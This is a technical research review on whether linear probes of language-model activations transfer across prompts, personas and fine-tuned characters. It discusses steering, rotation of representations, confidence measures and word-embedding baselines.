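To test the probe's response to harm directly, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics. They supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and applied the probe at its end. On average, harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than their harmless counterparts under the Assistant and 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

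Gilg and colleagues used a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors, to test whether the words of the conversation could produce this reversal by themselves, since the evil prompt is part of the text. They trained a probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B to predict the same utilities and gave it the same conversations. This probe's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

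This encoder is a strong baseline. The earlier write-up had used a small one with 22 million parameters, whose correlation on topics left out of training was only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe. A commenter objected that such a small model wasn't a fair baseline, and the larger encoder then nearly matched the 0.63 scored by a probe on Gemma before its chat training. In the later study, the encoder's readouts also flipped between true and false statements when the prompt required lies, so its failure to flip for harm isn't a general inability to register a change of persona.

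However, the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied reply. At the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank towards zero without crossing it. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank this way at both positions. The transfer score of +0.243 came from the end of the user's message, where the probe's response to harm does seem mostly to fade, as in the example about clarity. We therefore can't use the reversal to interpret that score. A more direct check would be to correlate the readouts with the evil persona's utilities separately among harmful and harmless tasks.

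Comparing changes avoids much of this difficulty. In the earlier write-up, the researchers gave Gemma prompts such as "You hate cheese" and measured the change in each task's readout and in the model's chance of choosing that task. A fixed property of the task, such as clarity, cancels out of both changes if the probe responds to it equally with and without the prompt. The two changes correlated at 0.95 for tasks about the prompt's topic and at 0.65 for all tasks. Much of the 0.95 probably comes from the broad difference between being told to love and to hate something. Still, a probe that read only fixed facts about the tasks could not have followed the shifts in either direction.

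A harder version used ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character a strong interest or dislike. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first among 50. I find these results and the rise from 0.11 to 0.63 more convincing than the evil persona's transfer score.

### Steering

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction influences choices, by adding it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, changes of up to 6% of the average activation size moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing results, so the exact range is exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

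The same direction, still trained only on the Assistant, worked under all six other persona prompts, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. In open-ended conversation, it strengthened whichever character was active. On questions inviting self-reflection, a judge's rating of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil prompt but stayed at the bottom of the scale under the Assistant. If the direction stood for evil or for good, its effect should not have depended on the character in this way.

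Steering is therefore stronger evidence of a shared feature in Gemma than the correlations are. However, removing the direction from the activations left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. The researchers then trained a second probe on what remained, and it predicted preferences under a range of personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58, so the personas seem to share at least two dimensions.

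In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities better than in Gemma, but steering along its direction moved choices by only 0.06. The steering test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering along a single direction is known to work less well in models like Qwen, which send each token through only some of their components.

### Is the probe reading compliance with the prompt?

All of these results could also come from a probe that measures how well a task fits the prompt, not what the persona prefers. A harmful task fits the evil prompt, and a cheese task doesn't fit "You hate cheese", so such a probe would follow each persona's choices without representing what any persona values.

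Gilg and colleagues first cite their steering results as evidence that the direction does not simply increase compliance with the persona prompt. The evil character chose whichever task they boosted with the direction, including the harmless one. Increased compliance should have pushed the character towards the harmful task regardless of which task they boosted. Steering also kept most of its effect when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message.

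These experiments show what happens when researchers add the direction to the activations, while the transfer scores depend on what the direction reads from unmodified activations. Two other parts of the reply address the readouts. One uses prompts with competing instructions, such as to love mathematics and hate cheese, followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how the model should weigh the two instructions, yet changes in the readouts correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the experiment. A probe for overall fit with the prompt might show similar correlations if it weighed the instructions as the model does, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a probe for preferences.

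The other part uses versions of Llama-3.1-8B with characters trained into their weights, which need no persona prompt. A probe trained on the original model beat output agreement for all eleven characters, and compliance with a persona prompt can't explain that result. The comparison does favour the probe, because it used whichever of five layers worked best for each character.

Gilg and colleagues add that they trained the probe without any persona prompt. They concede that this is a plausibility argument, not evidence, because compliance could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. They don't claim to have ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on which task stands out in context.

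Transfer to a trained-in character failed in one case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's, although probes trained and tested on the same character reached 0.94 and 0.71. The sadist ranked topics in roughly the reverse of the Assistant's order, so a faint trace of the Assistant's preferences would produce a small negative correlation.

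Fine-tuning a model to play a character doesn't always change the direction a probe finds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on 30 models fine-tuned to adopt personas, and their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with that of a probe trained on the original model. Those probes were trained on plain factual statements, and adopting a persona is less likely to change how a model represents these than how it represents the tasks the persona likes. The sadist experiment differed from that study in the property probed, the model and the training recipe. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that a larger model like Qwen may have enough capacity to keep its personas' preferences more separate than Gemma does.

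## Can a low score hide a shared feature?

A probe trained on the Assistant character failed on the sadist character fine-tuned into Qwen-3.5-122B, although a separate probe for each character worked well. The model may store the two characters' preferences separately. Or it may use the same internal feature for both, but fine-tuning has moved that feature to a part of activation space where the Assistant's probe can't detect it. Changing the prompt could also move the feature out of the probe's reach.

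### Shifts, changes of scale and rotations

Suppose that switching from prompt A to prompt B changes every item's activation by the same rule:

h_B(x) = cQh_A(x) + v

Here v is a fixed vector, c is a positive number, and Q rotates or reflects the whole cloud of activations without changing the distances between items. A probe fitted under A then gives the readout

f_A(h_B(x)) = c(Qᵀw)·h_A(x) + w·v + b

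The shift v and the scale c can greatly lower R-squared without affecting the correlation, and recalibrating the readouts with a new slope and intercept corrects both. To check for a shift alone, the experimenter can recentre the activations by subtracting B's mean and adding A's, without using any of B's answers. This is safe if the same items appear under both prompts, but if the sets contain different items, such as people born later in B's set than in A's, recentring would erase a true difference.

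A rotation can lower the score more, because it changes what the probe reads. Suppose each activation contains only two numbers. Under A, the first tracks birth year and the second tracks fame, and under B they swap. The frozen probe now reads fame. If fame is unrelated to birth year, the correlation is zero, even though the distances between people's activations are unchanged. Refitting the probe on B's activations would reveal this, because the new probe would recover the birth years perfectly.

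A partial rotation can lower a probe's score only slightly. If the positive and negative examples form two round clouds of equal size, turning the line between their centres by an angle θ away from the probe's direction multiplies the separation along the probe by cos θ. An AUROC of 0.90 then falls to 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.74 at 60 degrees and 0.50 at 90 degrees.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured such an effect when the model changed and the prompts stayed the same. The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees between four base models and the models trained from them. Yet when the base models' probes were applied unchanged to the new models, their AUROC on held-out types of request changed by less than 0.03. In the four models trained on another model's reasoning, the unchanged probes should have kept 82% to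 86% of the separation achieved by each new model's own probe, according to the cosine rule. They kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its readouts. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a request began with "How", turned by similar amounts in these models, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

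The same study shows why thresholds need recalibrating. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another. AUROC also fell from around 0.9 to between 0.67 and 0.84, so a uniform shift in the readouts can explain only part of the loss.

### What a new instruction does to the activations

Real prompts may not follow the rule above. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how complicated a map must be to turn one prompt's activations into another's. They studied three language models and three models that also accept images. In one experiment, a model processed 1,920 short stories, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?"

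At each layer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps from the last-token activation under the first question to the last-token activation under the second. Each map includes the one before it as a special case. They tested the maps on held-out items and recorded how much R-squared each step added.

| Map | What it can do to the activations | Size of the gain in R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same vector to every item | Largest |
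| Rotation with uniform scaling | Also turn or reflect the whole cloud and resize it | Third |
| Axis scaling | Also stretch each axis separately after the rotation | Small, about equal to the nonlinear step |
| Affine | Also mix the axes in any linear way | Second |
| Nonlinear | Also bend the cloud, using a small neural network | Small, about equal to axis scaling |

This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair tested, including pairs whose first question was unrelated to the text. Translation dominated the early layers, where the prompt changed the activations only slightly. The other steps mattered more in the middle and late layers.

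The R-squared here uses an unusual baseline: a map scores 0 if it does no better than leaving A's activations unchanged, and 1 if it reproduces B's activations exactly. This baseline favours translation. Suppose the squared distance between an item's two activations averages 100, and 90 of that comes from the difference between the two prompts' means. Translation then scores 0.90, even if the other 10 includes a complete rearrangement of the items. A frozen probe's correlation depends on how the items are arranged around their mean, so a high R-squared for translation doesn't guarantee good transfer.

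The instruction changed the relative distances between items. Under the emotion question, stories expressing the same emotion should sit closer together than under the topic question. Translation, rotation and uniform scaling can't produce this change because they preserve relative distances. Axis scaling recovered some of it, the affine map recovered nearly all of it, and the nonlinear map did only slightly better. A new linear probe should therefore often succeed where a frozen one fails. But the maps were fitted to whole activations, so a map that explains most of the change could still miss the single direction that encodes a birth year.

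### Replacing one prompt's activations

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the maps change the model's answers. They ran the model under prompt A, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. To set an upper limit, they inserted the item's real activation from prompt B instead. Translation alone often changed the answers, and each richer map brought the answers closer to this limit.

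In one example, the model saw an image and the question "What is the capital of France?", and the maps targeted the question "How many people are in this image?" Without an edit, the model answered "Paris". With translation, it repeatedly answered "two", regardless of the image. With rotation and uniform scaling, its answers varied with the image and matched those produced by B's real activations in five of the seven examples.

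The activation under the France question may therefore have contained the count in a form that later layers could not use until the map rotated it. But those layers still had access to the image, so the rotated activation may just have been a better instruction to count.

To test whether the maps depended on exact wording, the researchers fitted maps to the activations from each of three paraphrases of the target question and scored them against the activations from the original. For Llama-3-8B and the emotion question, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. For an image model asked about artistic style, they came close only in the deeper layers. A frozen probe is therefore more likely to keep working on a paraphrased question in later layers, though translation may account for much of the agreement.

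### When only a refitted probe works

A probe trained on A sometimes fails under B, even though a new probe trained on B's activations and answers succeeds. *From photos to sketches* found a similar pattern with pictures. Activations for drawings and sketches held information about whether an object was natural or manmade, but a classifier trained on photos did no better than chance on either. A classifier trained on drawings worked on sketches. The paper concludes that drawings and sketches preserve the information in a different format from photos.

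High refitted accuracy shows that the information is present under B. But the model could have one representation that changes position with the prompt, or two separate ones that track the same quantity. Refitted cross-prediction from A's activations to B's answers can't distinguish these cases either, because it also fits new weights.

Fitting an unrestricted linear map from B's activations to A's, then applying the frozen probe, adds very little. If the map is fitted with ridge regression, the result is mathematically identical to a new probe trained, with the same penalty, to predict A's readouts from B's activations. Such a probe would succeed even if the two prompts used separate representations.

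A map limited to rotation is a stricter test, because the same rotation has to align every feature at once. In 4,096 dimensions it still has about 8.4 million free parameters, so the experimenter should fit it on different items from those used in the test, and preferably on a different kind of item. If a rotation fitted on questions about rivers also transferred a birth-year probe to matching questions about people, the result would be hard to explain if the two representations were unrelated. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the river questions don't determine the rotation along directions in which the rivers don't vary.

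Such a success would show that a simple rule connects the two representations, but not that the model applies this rule. Because the model's weights are the same under every prompt, later layers that use a birth year along one direction can't automatically use it along another. Low frozen transfer can therefore reflect a real difference in how the model processes the two prompts, even when an experimenter can correct for that difference.

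### Different layers and curved codes

A feature may also appear at different depths under different prompts. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. On average, the probes first reached an AUROC of 0.65 about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% of the way through for mathematics. For one set of school-level problems, they reached it between 30% and 60% of the way through. An experimenter who probed only the layer a quarter of the way through would have found the signal for the factual questions but missed it for the school problems. However, the early signal for factual questions may reflect only their wording, since a classifier given only the words of the question usually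 did as well.

An experimenter can detect such a delay with a table that has a row for each layer where a probe was trained under A and a column for each layer where it is tested under B. High scores away from the diagonal suggest that the same direction appears earlier or later. A 32-layer model gives 1,024 cells, so the experimenter should choose a cell using one set of items and report its score on another. The same method works for token positions.

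A linear probe can also score poorly because the model encodes values along a curve. Suppose the values are spaced evenly once around a circle, so that two coordinates identify each value exactly. The best linear probe still reaches an R-squared of only 6/π², or about 0.61, because the lowest and highest values are next to each other. If the model encoded the values along a straight line under A and around this circle under B, even a refitted linear probe would underestimate how much information B preserves, but a nonlinear probe would detect it.

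### Answers that barely vary

Sometimes the score is low because B's answers vary little. If B's answers have a standard deviation of 20 and the readouts typically miss by 3, R-squared is about 0.98. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2, the same errors give an R-squared of −1.25. Rank correlation has a related problem, because items with identical answers have no order to predict.

Stated confidence is prone to this. In the same study, Ghosh and colleagues asked the five models to express confidence in their answers to 3,000 questions in three ways: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored 0. The rank correlations were very low:

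| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | +0.247 |

Of the 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above. This compression could limit the rank correlation. If one scale has only two values, with a share p of the items at one of them, and the other scale has no ties, the highest possible rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). Treating all ratings of 90 or above as one value and all lower ratings as another would give a limit of about 0.57, just under the 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set in advance as their standard for agreement. The real ratings had more than two values, so the true limit was probably higher.

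Before interpreting a low correlation, experimenters can check whether a high one was possible. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) calculates the highest rank correlation that the observed answers allow, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) first confirms that no single value dominates.

But compression can't explain all of the disagreement. The observed +0.126 is far below even the pessimistic limit of 0.57. The model also chose to pass in 26.8% of cases rated 90 or above. A model that was 90% sure should expect to gain 0.7 points by answering, so passing is inconsistent with those ratings. Compression also pulls a correlation towards zero without making it negative. Pooling the five models could make it negative if the models with the highest ratings also passed most often.

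### Why another study found close agreement

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, got almost the opposite result. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models that reason in writing before giving a final answer. Whenever a model proposed an answer to a competition mathematics problem, they added the words "My confidence in this answer" and one of three scales: 0 to 9, 1 to 100, or "low", "medium" and "high". They then compared the rankings of the proposals under each pair of scales. The rank correlation, averaged over the three pairs, ranged from 0.932 to 0.963 across the models.

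They calculated confidence by averaging the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it, which avoids many ties. Suppose a model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% for one proposal, but 95% and 5% for another. It would most likely write "9" both times, so recording only the written number would miss the difference between the averages, which are 8.6 and 8.95.

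The wording was also much more uniform. All three prompts began with the same words, and none asked the model to make a decision with points at stake. The two numerical scales correlated most strongly with each other, at 0.97 to 0.98, while their correlations with the verbal scale were 0.91 to 0.96. The choice of items may also have raised the correlations. The items came from repeated attempts at only 30 problems, and a model often proposed the same answer several times in one attempt, so the same differences between easy and hard problems were counted many times.

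Neither study shows how much each of these differences matters. Rounding the averaged ratings in the second study to whole numbers would test the effect of ties. The models also differed in size and training, so part of the gap might remain even if the methods matched exactly.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the activations behind the three scales using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two sets of activations match in their pattern of similarities between items. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling don't affect the score, so it can detect a common arrangement that a frozen probe would miss. The average was between 0.876 and 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. But like the nested maps, the score describes the whole arrangement, so a high value doesn't show that confidence in particular is shared.

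Their results include a more direct example of a feature that written answers understate. They took the difference between the average activations for high and low stated confidence, then used this direction unchanged to read the activations at the end of each proposed answer, before any question about confidence. In two of the three models, these readouts correlated at 0.49 and 0.64 with whether the model stopped reasoning at that answer, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In the third model, the readouts did not correlate with stopping.

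### Why A to B can differ from B to A

Neuroscientists also use frozen transfer, as Kaplan and colleagues described, and call one version of it cross-condition generalisation performance. This version trains a decoder on some experimental conditions and tests it on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts it with ordinary cross-validation, which holds out some trials from every condition.

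A low score on this measure can reveal a connection. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, but 0.32 for the prey they hadn't chosen. Both scores were far from the chance level of 0.5. The second was below it, which means the brain activity distinguished left from right along a similar axis, but in reverse. The paper also notes that a linear relation between two codes doesn't guarantee that one decoder will work for both.

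Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. In an earlier brain-imaging study, Eger and colleagues found that classifiers trained to distinguish numbers written as digits also worked when the numbers were shown as groups of dots, but classifiers trained on dots did not work on digits. They took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also learn to respond to digits.

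van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that noise alone can produce such a difference. They simulated two datasets with exactly the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the noise levels were very different.

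A classifier trained on noisy data can score higher on clean data than a classifier trained on clean data scores on noisy data, because fitting averages out some of the noise in the training examples, while each test example keeps all of its own. Suppose two classes are 4 standard deviations apart in clean data and 1 apart in noisy data. A classifier trained on the noisy data might have a cosine of only 0.6 with the ideal direction, which leaves a separation of 2.4 in the clean data and an AUROC of 0.96. Even a perfect classifier trained on the clean data would have a separation of only 1 in the noisy data, and an AUROC of 0.76.

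A language model's activations don't vary randomly when the prompt stays fixed, but other differences between items can play the role of random variation if one prompt makes them more prominent than another does. This may help explain why the "contrarian" persona's probe was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best. An experimenter can check this by comparing each transfer score with the within-pattern score for the prompt being tested. If a probe trained under prompt A does as well under prompt B as B's own probe, B's activations limit the score, and a higher score from B to A doesn't show that the features differ.

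A difference in noise is only one possible cause of asymmetry. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated a case in which one dataset used only some of the informative locations in the other. Training on the dataset with fewer informative locations transferred better even when the noise levels were equal, much as Eger and colleagues had proposed for digits and dots. An asymmetry in a transfer table could therefore be evidence that the model uses under one prompt only part of what it uses under the other, but only if the experimenter has ruled out a difference in noise.

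## Could the probe be reading facts about the item and not the model's estimate?

A cross-pattern test changes the wording around an item but keeps the item's name, so any fact a probe can pick up from the name is available under every pattern, whether or not the model uses it to answer. A probe trained to predict life expectancy might detect only that Chad is in Africa. Keeping Chad out of the training set doesn't prevent this, because the set still contains other African countries.

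### A probe that detects only the continent

Suppose a model states a life expectancy for every country, and continental averages account for 60% of the variance in its answers. A probe that detects only the continent and outputs that continent's average answer then has an R-squared of 0.6. If the continental averages are the same under a second pattern, the probe scores 0.6 there too.

The probe can beat both baselines even if the model has no stable estimate for any country. Suppose the model's answers within each continent are guesses, unrelated between the two patterns. The output agreement is then 0.6, but the readouts correlate with B's answers at √0.6, or 0.77, because they contain none of the guesswork. Agreement alone would predict a correlation of only 0.77 × 0.6, or 0.46. The model does share a feature between the patterns, but that feature is the continent, not an estimate for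 Chad.

To expose the problem, the experimenter can score the probe within groups by subtracting each continent's mean from the readouts and from the answers, then correlating what remains. The continent probe's readouts all become zero, so they can't order the countries within a continent. An overall score can hide this weakness. For example, if 60% of the variance in the answers is between continents, an overall R-squared of 0.75 could combine perfect predictions of the continental averages with an R-squared of only 0.375 within continents.

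Holding out whole groups is a harder test. The experimenter trains the probe on four continents and tests it on the fifth, repeating this for each continent. A probe that only detects continents has no training data for the held-out one, so its best prediction there is the average of the other four. With five continents of equal size, its pooled R-squared falls from 0.6 to about −0.34. A probe that reads life expectancy along one direction should still work.

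### Maps, timelines and held-out regions

Gurnee and Tegmark had this worry about their own probes. If a model has a separate feature for being in each country, a probe can add these features together, weighting each by the country's latitude, and so learn a map that the model doesn't contain.

They tested this by holding out one country, century or similar block at a time. Their measure, the proximity error, is the share of items whose predictions land closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. These are the results for Llama 2 70B:

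| Items | R-squared, ordinary split | Block held out | Error, ordinary split | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
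| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for places more than doubled when their country was left out of the training set, but stayed well below 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They could not rule out features that encode membership in regions that cross national borders. Also, when a country is left out, its neighbours are still in the training set, and when a century is left out, the centuries on either side usually are too.

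Their prompt variations are less informative on this point. Adding explicit questions hardly changed accuracy, while putting ten random tokens before each name or writing names in capitals lowered the scores. Accuracy would be stable across sensible questions whether the probe was reading a shared estimate or country membership.

*Position* (2024) objected that this kind of success is too easy to achieve. It gives the example of a small model for central-bank communications. The model's activations also predict inflation, although nobody trained it to link those texts to consumer prices.

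### How far do word statistics get?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran four published analyses without a language model. He replaced the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector summarising the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name or passage by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. He tried three sets of vectors, including GloVe.

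For places and dates, he used Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of worldwide places and historical figures, with their original split. The group averages in the last row come from a hypothetical predictor that is given each item's true country or century.

| Source of the prediction | Places: R-squared (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Year of death: R-squared | Correlation within centuries |
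|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True group's average | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Word averages explain about half the variance through words that are associated with a place's longitude without specifying it. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of words tied to American universities, such as "ucla".

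The language models do better, but Barenholtz argues that most of their advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Replacing each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R-squared from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though every place in a country then had the same prediction.

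The evidence for countries is stronger than the evidence for centuries. Dates of death in this dataset span almost 2,800 years, so 99.6% of their variance lies between centuries, and even a real estimate of the year would order people poorly within a century if it were imprecise. If its errors were random, and w is the share of variance within groups, the expected correlation within groups would be

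√(wR² / (wR² + 1 − R²))

For year of death, w is 0.004. The formula predicts correlations within centuries of 0.12 for Llama, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, almost exactly what Barenholtz observed, so these low correlations are not evidence against a continuous year estimate. For places, the formula predicts 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude with Llama, well above the observed 0.35 and 0.23. Llama's probe therefore seems to rely on country membership more than it would if it were reading an evenly blurred map.

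However, Llama's activations contain more detail than that probe used. Barenholtz removed everything that a country label could linearly predict from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's ordering of places within countries correlated with their true latitude at 0.55 and their true longitude at 0.53. After he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

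Averaged word vectors are handicapped because they don't identify which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. On the items it covers, R-squared was 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the same items, and Pythia 0.77, 0.81 and 0.74. Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates, but R-squared overstates how close the match is. The median error was 2,448 km for the article vectors, 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names, and the experimenter has already identified the right article for each name.

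No method generalised well to continents left out of the probe's training data. The pooled R-squared was negative for every method, including Llama (−0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude). Even a model with a real map could fail this severe test, because a probe trained without the Americas sees hardly any longitudes like theirs. Llama's median error there was 152 degrees. When Barenholtz held out blocks of death years, the language models did a little better than the word vectors, with 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe.

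### Pain and emotion

The other two analyses concern claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from matched sentences about fear, sadness or nothing unpleasant. On sentences held out from fitting, the models reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for averaged word vectors and 0.73 for a simple keyword classifier. The word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71 when separating pain from intense positive experiences, a test that all the language models passed.

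Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters' feelings without naming the emotion, then found directions for the emotions in its activations. Their stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions. Word vectors picked out the right emotion from twelve in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Even a direction built only from the emotion's name got 28% to 33%. Stories that avoid the word "grief" evidently still contain many words that tend to appear near it in other text. Without the original stories, nobody can tell how much of Claude's performance such words would explain.

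Barenholtz claims that decoding accuracy, even on new items, can't distinguish an internal model of the world from fixed word associations. He does not conclude that language models lack such a model. He leaves aside the experiments in which researchers changed a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, because evidence from word vectors doesn't bear on them.

### Can text statistics produce a real estimate?

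One reply is that word associations and a real estimate are compatible, because a model may acquire its estimate from those associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen.

Take the time of year. Suppose each word i is most common around some date t_i, so that its probability at date t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, the probability that words i and j appear together is

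P(i)P(j)(1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K depends only on the gap between the two dates. Karkada and colleagues prove that word-embedding methods turn this regularity into coordinates. Along each main axis of the embedding, the position of a month follows a sine or cosine wave of its date, so the months form a circle. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead, and a linear probe can recover the year by adding up a few of the waves. The same shapes appear in the activations of large language models.

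Enough seasonal words appear more often near some months than others to determine each month's coordinates. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". When Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month co-occurrence from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

This weakens one inference from Barenholtz's results. If word vectors contain a date coordinate, their success doesn't show that the language model lacks one. But a coordinate's origin doesn't show whether the model uses it to answer a question about dates. The theory is also about fixed vectors, while a language model can adjust its representation to the context. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt showing that "May" meant the month made the model's month representations more circular from layer to layer.

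To separate the two accounts, an experimenter needs items whose associations point to the wrong value. For a twentieth-century historian who wrote only about ancient Rome, word associations would pull a decoded birth year towards antiquity. Suppose the model gives the right century under both patterns. If the decoded year also falls in that century, the probe is reading something closer to an estimate, but if it shifts towards antiquity, the probe is reading associations. Barenholtz calls for tests of this kind, alongside held-out groups.

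### When the readout beats the answer

A probe can also recover more information about an item than the model's answer conveys. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained linear probes on true statistics for US counties, European regions and listed companies. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the probes' predictions with the numbers the models wrote.

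For well-known quantities such as population, the model's written answers were as good as the probes' estimates or better. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probes were much better. Grouping by state doesn't explain the probes' advantage. Buckmann and colleagues kept all the counties of a state on the same side of the train-test split, and the probes also beat the written answers within most large states for every variable the researchers could test except population.

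On these obscure statistics, the probe's readout differs from the model's stated estimate. Llama 3 8B's answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's readouts were more spread out. The probe apparently used weights learned from true data to combine facts about a county into a better estimate than the model gave. For companies, it did about as well on most variables when the prompt contained only the company's name as when it also mentioned the statistic. Probes trained on other statistics did not transfer reliably to a new one, which also suggests that they weren't reading a general signal for the number the model was about to write.

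A probe that reads facts about a county instead of the model's estimate could look stable under many prompts, because those facts don't change with the prompt. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the answers may also correlate with facts such as a county's state or a company's industry.

### Baselines built from the prompt

A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly may be reading facts about the prompt. Some questions are harder than others, and their wording can reveal this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested how much activations improve on predictions made from the question alone. The study used 784 factual questions, some about events after the models' training data ended, and read the activations just before the first word of the answer.

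Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to activations. One used the words of the question, and another used simple features such as its length and any year it mentions. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also had a human label for how difficult the question should be. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B:

| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best prompt-based classifier | Probe on activations | Gain over the best classifier |
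|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Correct answer, events before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
| Correct answer, obscure earlier facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or a wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |

The probe for earlier events beats always guessing the more common outcome by 32 points, but prompt features account for all but three of those points. Activations added more when predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). Kazei's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its activations must reflect it, whereas correctness also depends on the world. The refusal probe seems to detect something quite specific, because its direction corresponds most strongly to the word "As", which began most refusals ("As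 of my knowledge cutoff").

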